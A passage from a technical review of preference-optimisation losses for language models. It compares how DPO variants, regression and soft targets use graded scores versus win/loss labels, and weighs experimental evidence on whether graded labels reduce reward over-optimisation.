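Some methods use the score gap only to weight the loss. HelpSteer2's scaled Bradley-Terry loss multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of preference, such as 3 for the strongest label and 1 for the weakest. A weight of 0.2 on the example pair would make each training step a fifth as large, but every step would still widen the preferred response's lead.

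### Fitting the gap directly

Regression drops the logistic function and fits the lead to the score gap by squared error:

$$(D - m)^2$$

The loss has slope 2(*D* − *m*), so for the example pair it is smallest at *D* = 0.2. Unlike a soft target, regression corrects the lead more strongly the further the lead overshoots.

Regression also reacts more strongly to a wrong score than a soft target does. Suppose the judge mistakenly records a gap of 3 instead of 0.2. At the start of training, the slope of the loss is −6 for regression and −0.45 for a soft target. If judges sometimes make large errors, a few pairs can dominate training by regression.

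Two 2024 papers introduced the method, and both take the scores from a reward model. Fisch and colleagues call their version reward distillation. They train a reward model on preference data, then score both responses in each pair and fit *D* to the difference between the scores. The preference data can be ordinary win/loss labels, because the reward model turns them into finite gaps. Developers can regularise the reward model however they like, and it can be much larger than the language model they are training.

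Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use the same squared error in repeated rounds. In each round:

1. The current model writes a response to each prompt, and a second response comes from either the same model or a fixed dataset.
2. A reward function scores both responses.
3. Training fits the change in the model's log probability ratio to the score gap.
4. The updated model becomes the reference model for the next round.

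They wanted a simpler alternative to the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, which needs an extra network to estimate future reward and clips large updates to keep training stable.

Two recent methods build on this work. Cardinal DPO (2025), from Whitfill and Slocum, applies REBEL's squared error to people's payment values. Viano and colleagues (2026) combine regression with IPO in a method called RIPO, whose loss is

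$$\left(D - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\, m - \frac{1}{2}\right)^{2}$$

For the example pair, the minimum is at 0.7, the sum of 0.2 from the ratings and 0.5 from IPO's fixed target. RIPO and RDPO include the gap in the same way. RIPO has a stopping point because its squared error rises on both sides of the minimum, while RDPO's −log σ only falls.

Fisch and colleagues prove that regression on the true reward exactly solves the KL-penalised objective, whether or not preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof requires a dataset that covers every prompt and every pair of responses. With less coverage, regression has the same weakness as DPO and IPO, in that two responses can both lose probability to others outside the dataset even when the model fits the difference in their rewards exactly.

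Fisch and colleagues add a second KL penalty, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's. This penalty grows without limit as the trained model's probability of any response the reference model can write approaches zero. They also apply it to DPO with win/loss labels. An infinite gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses would require the rejected response's probability to reach zero, so the penalty gives DPO a finite stopping point even though the labels don't record how strong each preference is.

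### Adding wins and ratings together

ML-RDPO, the other main method from Viano and colleagues, adds the DPO loss to a regression loss:

$$-\log \sigma(D) + \frac{(m - D)^2}{2V}$$

The formula follows from treating the win and the rated gap as two independent measurements of the same true gap. *V* is the variance of the errors in the rated gap, so less reliable ratings get less weight. The minimum is where

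$$D = m + V\big(1 - \sigma(D)\big)$$

The win always pulls the lead above the rated gap, and *V* determines by how much. For the example pair, the minimum moves as follows:

| Variance of rating errors, *V* | Lead at the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.204 |
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.4 |

Viano and colleagues used *V* = 0.01, which makes the method almost pure regression for a pair like this one. At *V* = 100, the minimum is still finite but 17 times the rated gap.

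Adding the losses allows some pairs to lack ratings, and Viano and colleagues tested the method with half the ratings missing. But a pair without a rating has only the DPO part of the loss, so its lead has no upper limit.

### Which losses have a stopping point

The next table compares the slope of each loss at three leads, using the settings above and *V* = 0.01 for ML-RDPO. Training widens the lead when the slope is negative and narrows it when the slope is positive.

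| Method | Slope at *D* = 0 | Slope at *D* = 1 | Slope at *D* = 5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.007 | None |
| Offset | −0.55 | −0.31 | −0.008 | None |
| Geometric averaging | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 | None |
| Soft target | −0.05 | +0.18 | +0.44 | 0.2 |
| Regression | −0.4 | +1.6 | +9.6 | 0.2 |
| ML-RDPO | −20.5 | +79.7 | +480 | 0.204 |

A method can use graded labels without limiting over-optimisation. Offsets and geometric averaging both use the score gap, but their losses keep falling as the lead grows, even on a pair that judges can barely tell apart. IPO does limit the lead, stopping at 0.5 for every pair, but it doesn't use scores. With graded labels, a method could set a low stopping point for close pairs and a high one for clear pairs.

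### Reward models that learn ratings and levels

Developers can also use graded labels to train a separate reward model, then train the language model against it. The simplest approach fits the reward model's score for each response to its rating by minimizing squared error. For the example pair, the loss is smallest when the reward model outputs 0.8 and 0.6, which preserves the rated quality of each response as well as the gap between them.

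Human annotators often choose from ordered levels instead of giving a number. Liu, Pan and colleagues turn each level into a preference probability (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% on a five-level scale) and train the reward model with the same loss used for soft targets. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

In this scheme, no single label is exact for the example pair, because 55% is between "same" and "slightly better". The average would be right if annotators chose "same" 80% of the time and "slightly better" 20%. Liu, Pan and colleagues assume that labels are correct on average. They prove that finer scales then lead to the same reward model as win/loss labels when data are unlimited, but make a model less prone to fitting noise when data are limited.

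Five-level labels can be much less noisy than win/loss labels. For the example pair, the variance is about 0.25 for a win/loss label and about 0.01 for a five-level label, so one five-level label gives as much information about the average preference as roughly 25 win/loss labels.

The top of the scale has the same problem as a win/loss label: "better" corresponds to a probability of 100% and therefore to an infinite gap, whereas "slightly better" sets a finite gap of 1.1 Bradley-Terry points. Other developers use probabilities below 100%. Afsharrad and colleagues give an example with 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% for four strengths of preference, which correspond to finite gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. However, the developer has to choose these probabilities by hand.

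Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the boundaries between levels from the data. Their model divides the possible score gaps into intervals, one for each level. If *s* is the reward model's score gap for a pair and a level covers the interval from *a* to *b*, the probability of an annotator choosing that level is

$$\sigma(b - s) - \sigma(a - s)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose an annotator labels the example pair "slightly better", and that label covers gaps from 0.1 to 0.5. With the boundaries fixed, the loss is smallest when the gap is 0.3, the midpoint of that range.

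But training can also move the boundaries, and then the loss has no minimum. With boundaries at 0.1 and 0.5 and a gap of 0.3, the model gives the label a probability of 10%. Multiplying all three numbers by 10 raises the probability to 76%, and multiplying them by 100 raises it to almost 100%. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that whenever a model places every pair in the right interval, enlarging the scores and boundaries together keeps lowering the loss, however large they become.

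They therefore add a penalty on the squares of the boundaries, which keeps the middle intervals from expanding forever and lets the scores for those levels settle. The highest level has no upper boundary, though, so its loss still falls as the score gap grows. A reward model trained this way needs some other restraint, such as a limit on training time, for the pairs that annotators marked "significantly better".

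A bounded reward scale avoids infinite gaps altogether. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, have a language model rate each response from 1 to 9 and use the probabilities it assigns to the nine digits. The predicted chance of the winner being preferred is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the loser's:

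$$\sum_{s=1}^{9} p_w(s) \sum_{t<s} p_l(t)$$

Training maximises the logarithm of this probability, and the final reward is the average rating. The loss would be zero for a model that was certain of a 9 for the winner and a 1 for the loser, but also for one that was certain of a 6 and a 5. The loss therefore does not determine the gap between the ratings, which cannot exceed 8, although training tends to push the two distributions towards opposite ends of the scale.

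This basic version needs only win/loss labels. Chen and colleagues then label each response good, normal or bad and restrict its ratings to the matching part of the scale. For example, if good responses had ratings from 7 to 9 and normal ones from 4 to 6, the gap between a good and a normal response could be at most 5. Within those ranges, training still raises the winner's ratings and lowers the loser's. The labels give the ratings an absolute meaning, but they don't distinguish a narrow win from a decisive one when both pairs have the same two labels.

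### How the scale of the scores matters

A finite target limits how far the model moves only if the target is small enough. For soft targets and regression, the lead at which training stops is γ*m*, with γ = 1 if the method has no scaling constant. Since *D* is β times the log probability ratio, the total change in the log odds of winner over loser is

$$\frac{\gamma m}{\beta}$$

If the judge used a scale ten times as large, the example scores would be 8 and 6. The score gap would be 2, even though the quality of the responses would be the same. The table shows the effect when these are the only two possible responses and the reference model gives them equal probability.

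| Scores | γ | β | Lead at the minimum | Winner's odds multiplied by | Loser's final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 12% |
| 8 and 6 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 490 million | 0.0000002% |
| 8 and 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 12% |
| 8 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 12% |

In the second row, training almost eliminates a response that 45% of judges would prefer, even though the loss has a finite minimum. Dividing γ by ten or multiplying β by ten restores the original result.

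A badly scaled target can be worse than no target. For a score gap of 2, the slope of the regression loss at the start of training is −4, compared with −0.5 for DPO, so a short run of regression would move this pair further from the reference model than DPO would. A target that is too small leaves the model almost unchanged. With scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and β = 1, the odds of winner over loser would grow by only 22%.

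If the purpose is to match judges' preferences, the natural value for γ is the one at which σ(γ*m*) equals the share of judges who prefer the winner. Developers could estimate it from repeated comparisons of some pairs. For the example pair, γ would be 1 with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and 0.1 with scores of 8 and 6. Developers would still have to choose β, which depends on how much drift from the reference model they will accept.

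In RDPO, a rating gap of *m* adds *m*/β₁ to the log ratio, whatever the value of β. With β₁ = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 adds 2, and a gap of 2 adds 20. Raising β to keep the model close to its starting point would therefore reduce the effect of the wins but not of the ratings.

In REBEL, the number of rounds also matters because the reference model changes after each one, so a finite target in each round doesn't limit the total change over the run. If every round fitted the gaps exactly, five rounds at β = 0.1 would have the same effect as one round at β = 0.02. For the example pair, the log odds would change by 2 in each round and by 10 in total, changing the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

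The same issue arises when developers train a language model against a separate reward model. The nine-point scale in Chen and colleagues' method limits the gap between two scores to 8, but with β = 0.1 the ideal model could still multiply the odds of one response over another by *e*⁸⁰. In *Llama 2*, Meta rescaled the reward model's scores to a standard average and spread before applying the KL penalty, so multiplying all the raw scores by ten would have no effect.

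Rescaling standardizes the reward's units but doesn't set the strength of the penalty, β. Meta set β to 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 models and 0.005 for its larger ones. At 0.01, a one-standard-deviation lead in reward would multiply the ideal model's odds of producing the higher-scoring response by *e*¹⁰⁰. Training ended long before that point, because Meta ran only 200 to 400 updates and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

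## Do graded scores reduce over-optimisation in experiments?

Models trained on graded labels are often somewhat better than models trained on win/loss labels, but few experiments show that they over-optimise less. The most direct evidence is a 2024 experiment in which quality kept rising with graded labels after it had stopped rising with win/loss labels. The effect was small, and GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the measure of quality.

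### What a decisive test needs

A decisive test would change only the type of label. One judge would score every response in a dataset, and researchers would then make two copies of the dataset, one with the scores and one recording only which response in each pair scored higher. They would train the same model on each copy and measure true quality at increasing KL divergence from the reference model.

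Experiments should measure quality independently of the labels, for example with a checkable task or a different judge. If the same judge supplies the labels and evaluates the results, the test can reveal mistakes in what the model learned from that judge, but not the judge's own biases.

Graded labels could improve a model without reducing over-optimisation, which is why it matters to measure quality at several distances. In the worked example based on Gao and colleagues' formula, the gain in quality peaked at 1.79 at a distance of 4.5. If graded labels raised the gain by 20% at every distance, the peak would be 2.15, but quality would still start to fall at 4.5. A comparison of two finished models would show the improvement but not whether the turning point had moved.

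A third copy of the data, in which every winner has the same soft target (say, 80%), would also help by showing whether the strength of each preference adds anything. Soft targets based on scores set a finite target for the winner's lead and separate narrow wins from decisive ones, whereas a uniform target does only the first.

### Smaller leads and better responses

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* meets the first condition of the test. The researchers had PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, compare pairs of responses from six datasets. For graded labels, they used the probability it gave to each response being better, averaged over both orders of presentation. For win/loss labels, they kept only the more probable winner. They trained PaLM 2-XS, a smaller model, on both kinds of label.

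The researchers credit soft labels with reducing over-optimisation based on two quantities they plotted during training on two of the datasets: the change in the probabilities of the winning and losing responses, and the winner's lead in implicit reward. DPO lowered both probabilities sharply and widened the lead quickly. Geometric averaging, which shrinks the training signal for close pairs, widened the lead more slowly, but the researchers give no figure for the difference.

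Neither quantity measures quality, so the plots can't show the fall in quality that defines over-optimisation. The win rates from the same study suggest that a slower-growing lead is a poor indicator of over-optimisation. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's response to one that PaLM 2-L had written.

| Dataset | DPO, win/loss labels | Ordinary soft targets | Geometric averaging |
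|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic, helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic, harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan (everyday planning) | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, confident labels removed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plasma Plan, mostly low-confidence labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Ordinary soft targets changed the responses' probabilities less than DPO did, but they performed worse than DPO on five of the six datasets. Geometric averaging used the same graded labels and beat DPO on all six, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. The effect of graded labels therefore depended heavily on the loss. On Plasma Plan, the win rates against GPT-4's plans were 66.2% for DPO, 35.7% for soft targets and 72.4% for geometric averaging.

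The researchers blame the mismatch from their toy problem, where a model trained with soft targets learned the preferences accurately but its most probable response was poor. In these experiments, they always generated text by taking the most probable token. Alternatively, soft targets may have changed the model too little. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would help to separate these explanations.

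Another experiment on Plasma Plan comes closer to measuring over-optimisation. The model estimated its own preferences between newly written responses and trained on those estimates, so they served as the proxy. Converting the estimates into hard labels (wins and losses) made DPO's responses worse, while geometric averaging improved them. We would expect this if hard labels exaggerate a proxy's errors, but the researchers did not report how quality varied with distance from the reference model.

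There are two reasons to expect smaller gains elsewhere. PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the win rates partly reflect its biases. The standard datasets also had few close pairs. Most of their soft labels were between 95% and 100%, which is little different from a plain win, so the researchers wrote new responses to create more close pairs.

### Quality during longer training

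Kim and colleagues (2024) did track quality during training. They used the UltraFeedback dataset, in which GPT-4 had rated each response from 1 to 10, and turned the differences between ratings into soft targets. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model for three passes through the data and tested it after each pass on MT-bench, where GPT-4 gives answers to 160 questions scores out of 10.

During the third pass, DPO's average lead on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-bench score fell. With soft targets, the lead stayed moderate and the score rose. This fits the argument that hard targets do the most harm when training repeats labels the model has already fitted. But the evidence is only three checkpoints for each method, and the soft-target model did poorly after its first pass, when Kim and colleagues suspect it was underfitting.

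Their experiment with best-of-*n* sampling is closer to the decisive test. They trained ordinary and soft-target reward models on the same data, then used each to choose among *n* responses from an unchanged language model. The comparison therefore holds the task and the KL divergence constant, and only the reward models' training labels differ.

With ordinary reward models, MT-bench scores peaked at *n* = 64 (a KL divergence of about 3.2). By *n* = 256 (a KL divergence of about 4.5), the score with the 2-billion-parameter reward model had dropped slightly. With soft-target reward models, scores were still rising at *n* = 256. The graded labels seem to have delayed the peak, but the experiment stopped too early to show by how much.

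The final scores of the directly trained models vary more. SHP, the other dataset in the table, consists of Reddit replies scored by users' votes.

| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | Soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

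The SHP results are more persuasive, because the labels came from Reddit users' votes and GPT-4 did the judging. DPO left the 7-billion-parameter model worse than it was before preference training, while soft targets based on the same votes improved it. Without scores from earlier in training, we can't tell whether the DPO model improved at first and then declined, or was learning the wrong thing from the start.

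The difference of 0.13 on UltraFeedback could easily be noise. When Kim and colleagues removed the 6% of pairs with equal ratings, DPO's score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. When they kept only the 35% of pairs with the largest rating gaps, the score was 7.07. Such a large change from removing so few pairs suggests that the scores vary a lot from run to run.

They also ran the control, in which every pair has the same soft target. Targets of 90% and 80% both scored 7.12, below DPO's 7.40. IPO, which also uses the same finite target for every pair, scored 6.50. A finite target did not help by itself in this experiment, so any benefit of the graded labels probably came from distinguishing close pairs from clear ones.

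### Reward at a given distance

Amini and colleagues (2024) measured both reward and KL divergence when they compared DPO with their offset version of it. In one task, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored pairs of reviews. DPO used only which review in each pair scored higher, while the offset version also used the size of the gap. They trained each method with 14 values of β and sampled twice from each model.

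The Pareto front consists of the results that no other result beats on both reward and KL divergence. The offset version produced every point on the front with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and 66% of the points with 7,500. In a second task, training a 2.7-billion-parameter model to avoid toxic text, it produced every point on the front with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, and 57% of the points with 10,000.

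These results show a better trade-off between reward and drift, but a Pareto front can't show over-optimisation. It excludes any model that drifts further than another and earns a lower reward, so it leaves out the part of the curve where quality falls. The same classifier labelled the data and measured the reward, so the experiment also wouldn't detect a model that exploited the classifier's errors.

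The form of the offset helps to explain the improvement. Amini and colleagues used the logarithm of the score gap, which is negative for gaps below 1. If the gap is *m*, the slope of the loss at the start of training is

$$\sigma(-\log m) - 1 = -\frac{m}{1+m}$$

For a gap of 0.2, the slope is −0.17, compared with −0.50 for DPO, so training initially pushes this close pair a third as hard as DPO does. For a gap of 2, the largest possible in the film-review task, the slope is −0.67. Using the plain gap as the offset pushes every pair harder than DPO does, and the model then needed a KL divergence of about 1 to reach a reward of 0.8. With the logarithmic offset, it needed about 0.4.

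Neither offset sets a point at which training should stop. In another comparison, Amini and colleagues held β fixed and increased the size of the offset, which tended to raise both the reward and the KL divergence. An offset can therefore improve the direction of training while moving the model further from its starting point.

In a third task, Amini and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale, and used GPT-4 as an independent judge to compare the results on 100 posts. At five settings of sampling randomness, the offset version beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons. The standard error for 100 posts is about 5 points, so only the 62% result is more than two standard errors from 50%. Amini and colleagues did not measure KL divergence in this task.

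### Biased preference data

Over-optimisation often exploits a bias in the data, such as a link between length and winning. Fisch and colleagues (2024) created such a bias on purpose. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human judgments of Reddit summaries, relabelled the pairs with it, and selected training sets of 30,000 pairs. The share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across the sets. The oracle itself preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs where the lengths clearly differed.

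For each training set, they compared DPO and IPO with reward distillation, which trains a reward model and then trains the language model to favour one summary over another by as much as the reward model's scores differ. The oracle measured the quality of the resulting summaries. Distillation clearly beat both alternatives when the longer summary won half the time or less, and it also beat them when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time.

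The best results on data that favoured short summaries came from distilling five reward models, each trained on a sample in which longer summaries won a different share of comparisons. At each step, training used whichever reward model was closest to the language model's current implicit rewards on that batch. On individual examples, the closest reward model often had the opposite length bias to the training set. To build such a group, developers have to know which bias to look for.

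The advantage nearly disappeared without an artificial bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, distillation from a single reward model and DPO each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons, and the rest were ties. Distillation from several reward models beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%.

These experiments tested graded targets, but each reward model learned from win/loss labels, so the judge never supplied the strength of a preference. The improvement shows that developers can get some of the benefit of finite targets from ordinary data. Iterative data smoothing, a 2024 method by Zhu and colleagues, rests on a similar idea. Fisch and colleagues describe it as using a trained model to supply soft labels for the data during training. Success with either method would not show that people should give scores instead of choosing winners.

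The comparison also provides little evidence about the decline after the peak. Training was long enough for hard targets to do damage, at 10,000 steps of 16 examples each, or a little over five passes through the data. But Fisch and colleagues used validation data to choose which version of each model to report and which β to use. Their results therefore compare roughly the best point each method reached. A developer who trained too long might see a larger difference.

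### Reward models on unfamiliar responses

If over-optimisation comes mostly from a proxy's mistakes on unfamiliar responses, graded labels could help by making reward models more accurate on those responses. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on four kinds of label: wins and losses, three levels, five levels, and exact preference probabilities. Models trained on finer labels were more accurate, both on data like the training set and on different data. In a second experiment, replacing some of the clear wins with ties, while keeping the number of training pairs the same, also improved the reward models.

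The advantage should shrink as the dataset grows, because in their theory all four kinds of label lead to the same reward model with unlimited data. Finer labels on the same responses also would not fix a gap in coverage.

Kim and colleagues also found that soft targets improved accuracy overall, but not on every kind of prompt. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, soft targets raised the overall score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model from 73.3 to 74.6. Its score on difficult chat prompts rose from 64.7 to 70.0, but its score on reasoning fell from 70.2 to 64.1. A language model trained against this reward model might therefore over-optimise less in conversation and more on reasoning problems.

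Higher accuracy does not guarantee better responses either. In the Plasma Plan experiments, DPO's implicit reward picked the winner in 94.0% of pairs like those in its training data, but in only 61.6% of pairs that included a response from GPT-4. Ordinary soft targets had the best average accuracy across the tests, yet models trained with them wrote the worst plans of the three methods.

### Continuous scores for mathematical reasoning

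The experiments above date from 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. Later comparisons have not settled whether graded scores reduce over-optimisation. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) used exact reward scores but compared the two methods at the same training step rather than at the same KL divergence, and Viano and colleagues (2026) mainly compared the win rates of trained models.

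In February 2026, Mohsin and colleagues tested continuous scores on a task with checkable answers. Their method, CU-DPO (continuous-utility DPO), works as follows:

1. A language model solves each of 450 mathematics problems with eight strategies, such as working backwards from the goal or checking each step. This gives 3,600 solutions.
2. An LLM judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, scores each solution between 0 and 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence combined.
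3. The method pairs the best solution to each problem with each of the other seven, giving 3,150 pairs. Training on them is meant to teach the model which strategy to choose.
4. The model tries to repair the 1,247 solutions that scored below 0.4, and keeps a repair only if the judge's score improves.
5. A second stage of training uses 2,680 more pairs, chosen to include both large and small score gaps.

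The two stages use 5,830 pairs in all. The following results are for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Best-of-8 sampling takes eight times as much compute to run as the other methods.

| Method | DeepMath | HARDMath2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 64.2% | 42.1% |
| DPO with win/loss labels | 65.3% | 43.2% |
| Best-of-8 sampling | 67.8% | 46.2% |
| CU-DPO | 69.8% | 48.7% |

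CU-DPO also beat win/loss DPO by about 3 points on programming (79.2% against 76.1%) and on a test of causal reasoning (83.3% against 80.1%).

Each mathematics test set has 150 problems, so a lead of 4.5 points on DeepMath is about seven problems. The lead is unlikely to be chance, because CU-DPO led for all seven models and on all three problem sets. But Mohsin and colleagues report *p* < 0.0001 for every comparison, based on three training runs each, and with three runs even their largest *t*-statistic, 18.64, corresponds to a two-sided *p* of about 0.003. The starting score of 64.2% is also puzzling, because a single run on 150 problems could give 64.0% or 64.7%, but nothing in between.

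The experiment does not measure over-optimisation, because Mohsin and colleagues do not report the judge's scores alongside the share of correct answers as the model moved away from its starting point. Final accuracy shows only that CU-DPO ended up better than the alternative.

### What else changed in CU-DPO

The improvement can't be credited to the scores alone, because Mohsin and colleagues also changed the training pairs. They say that win/loss DPO can't usefully compare two correct or two incorrect solutions, which suggests that the baseline used different pairs. CU-DPO also learned from repaired solutions, which were added to the pairs in the second stage of training. Accuracy on DeepMath was 66.1% after the first stage, so most of the improvement over the starting model came in the second.

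The first stage did not need scores. If a judge's preferences are consistent, a knockout tournament can find the best of eight solutions with seven win/loss comparisons. The best solution is then preferred to each of the other seven, which gives the pairs CU-DPO uses.

The second stage also doesn't separate strategy from execution as intended. Each pair is supposed to contain two solutions that use the same strategy, but 74% of the pairs contain two original solutions. Each problem had only one original solution per strategy, so the two solutions in those pairs must use different strategies.

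A further experiment varied the amount of second-stage data. Mohsin and colleagues measured the win rate of the DeepSeek-R1 model on held-out comparisons:

| Share of second-stage data | DPO with win/loss labels | CU-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46.8% | 45.6% |
| 50% | 50.7% | 52.6% |
| 75% | 53.9% | 56.1% |
| 100% | 56.4% | 58.9% |

Win/loss labels did slightly better than scores with the least data, and two other models showed the same pattern. Amini and colleagues found instead that score gaps helped most when pairs were scarce. This small advantage for win/loss labels also counts against the argument that scores make learning more efficient, which predicts that scores help most when there is little data. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that win/loss labels give stronger gradients when there are too few examples to calibrate the scores. But the loss they present is the ordinary DPO loss,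 which contains no scores, so both methods would have the same gradients on the same pairs.

### Does CU-DPO recover the scores?

Mohsin and colleagues claim to prove that the implicit rewards converge to the judge's scores, up to a constant for each problem. But in their data, the higher-scoring solution is always the preferred one. In their own proof, they derive the usual DPO slope of σ(*D*) − 1, where *D* is the preferred solution's lead in implicit reward. This slope is negative at every finite *D*, so the loss has no minimum at the score gap or at any other finite value.

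The proof then assumes that the model's preference probabilities match those of the Bradley-Terry model. This would be true if the researchers had drawn each winner at random, with a probability set by the score gap. The average gap in their pairs is 0.228, which would give the higher-scoring solution a 56% chance of winning. The lower-scoring solution would therefore win about 44% of the time, but in the actual data it never wins. The assumption would also hold if the researchers had used the 56% as a soft target instead of drawing winners at random.

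As evidence for the claim, they report that implicit reward rises almost linearly with the judge's score, with an *R*² of 0.97. But convergence to the scores requires a slope of exactly 1, and a high *R*² is possible with any slope, so the fit would be just as good if training had doubled every score gap.

### How many comparisons can scores save?

Their other theoretical claim is that scoring *K* solutions takes fewer judgments than comparing them, by a factor that grows as *K* log *K*. For eight solutions they put the saving at about 24 times. The calculation assumes that the researcher picks pairs at random, with repeats, until every possible pair has come up. Nobody needs to collect comparisons so wastefully. The following table compares three ways to rank eight solutions, assuming that every judgment is correct:

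| Choice of pairs | Comparisons for each problem | Comparisons per score |
|---|---|---|
| Random, until every pair has come up | about 110 on average | 14 |
| Every pair once | 28 | 3.5 |
| Efficient sorting | 16 | 2 |

The random method gives 14 here instead of 24 because the formula leaves out constant factors. Comparing every pair once needs no clever planning and reduces the saving to 3.5. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that sorting can do better than random sampling, but point out that sorting makes each choice of pair depend on earlier answers, which is inconvenient when annotators work in batches.

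The calculation also treats the judge's scores as exact, although an LLM judge gives somewhat different scores when it rates the same response again. And it covers only how many judgments are needed to find the right order. The judgments saved could be used to label more responses, which might reduce over-optimisation by improving coverage, but the theorem doesn't address how far training should go.

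### The experiments compared

In the table, only Kim and colleagues' best-of-*n* experiment measured quality at several known distances while changing little besides the labels.

| Study | Label contrast | Measure of true quality | Result | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* | Preference probabilities or only the likelier winner | Win rate judged by PaLM 2-L | Geometric averaging 1.5 to 2.7 points above DPO; ordinary soft targets usually below it | Same model labelled and judged; different β; no curve of quality against KL divergence |
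| Kim and colleagues, direct training | Rating or vote gaps, or only winners | MT-bench, judged by GPT-4 | DPO fell in the third pass while soft targets improved | Three checkpoints; GPT-4 also rated UltraFeedback |
| Kim and colleagues, best-of-*n* | Rating gaps or only winners | MT-bench, judged by GPT-4 | Peak at *n* = 64 with win/loss labels; still rising at 256 with soft targets | Small drop; GPT-4 also supplied the ratings |
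| Amini and colleagues | Score gaps or only winners | Labelling classifier; GPT-4 for summaries | Better trade-off between reward and KL divergence; small gain on summaries | Classifier labelled and judged; Pareto front hides any decline |
| Fisch and colleagues | Learned reward gaps or only winners | Oracle reward model; LLM judge for helpfulness | Clear gain on most biased data; near-tie on ordinary data | Gaps learned from win/loss labels; only selected checkpoints compared |
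| Liu, Pan and colleagues | Exact probabilities, five levels, three levels or wins | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Finer labels more accurate, including on different data | No language model trained against the reward models |
| Mohsin and colleagues | Continuous scores or win/loss labels | Correct answers to mathematics problems | 69.8% against 65.3% on DeepMath; win/loss ahead with 25% of the data | Different pairs and repaired solutions; over-optimisation not measured |

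## Are continuous scores easier to game?

The experiments so far changed the labels but kept the reward continuous. Some researchers think the continuous reward is itself a problem. Two responses almost never get the same continuous score, so training almost always favors the higher-scoring one, even when they are equally good. If the difference in score comes from a habit that is easy to copy, the model learns the habit.

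### Different scores for equally good answers

Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament had several events. They scored six correct answers and two wrong ones with Skywork V1, a leading open reward model. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, scored −1.3. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, scored −19.3, slightly below Jack Sock, a wrong answer, at −18.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 18-point gap between the two correct answers would mean odds of about 66 million to one that Djokovic is preferred to Farah.

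They propose two measures of a reward model. Let *u* be a response's true quality, in whole-number levels, and let ε be a tolerance, so that a score gap of ε or less counts as a tie. For two responses *a* and *b* to the same prompt,

$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

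Discriminative ability is how often a reward model scores the better response clearly higher, and specificity is how often it scores equally good responses as a tie. When scores within 3 points counted as a tie, Skywork V1 favoured the right answer in 10 of 12 pairs with one right and one wrong answer (83.3%), but tied only 4 of 16 pairs of equal quality (25%). Viswanathan and colleagues call low specificity oversensitivity. Standard benchmarks mostly measure discriminative ability, so an oversensitive reward model can still rank near the top.

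A continuous reward model can have this fault even if it ranks quality perfectly. Suppose each score is the true level plus an error of at most half the distance between levels. The better response always scores higher, but equally good responses almost never tie. Suppose also that the errors are spread evenly over that range, and that two scores count as tied if they differ by at most ε, measured as a fraction of the distance between levels. Discriminative ability for neighbouring levels is then 1 − ε²/2, and specificity is ε(2 − ε). Their average is highest at ε = ⅔, where it is 83%. If responses are simply good or bad, a single cut-off halfway between the two levels raises both measures to 100%.

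These errors do not average out during training, because the reward model repeats them. If it consistently favours singles champions, the language model can learn to name them. The training algorithm can also magnify small errors. Viswanathan and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and usually divides by the group's spread. After that division, two responses that score 1.0 and 1.1 affect training as much as two that score 0 and 10.

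The argument depends on whether equally good responses are common. If quality varies continuously, exact ties never happen, and any difference in score could be real. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that people can perceive only a limited number of differences, and that preferences between equally useful answers reflect personal taste or bias. Their reply is convincing for a question about Wimbledon but less so for a short story. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* often preferred one of two responses they had rated equally helpful, and some of those preferences may well have reflected real differences in quality.

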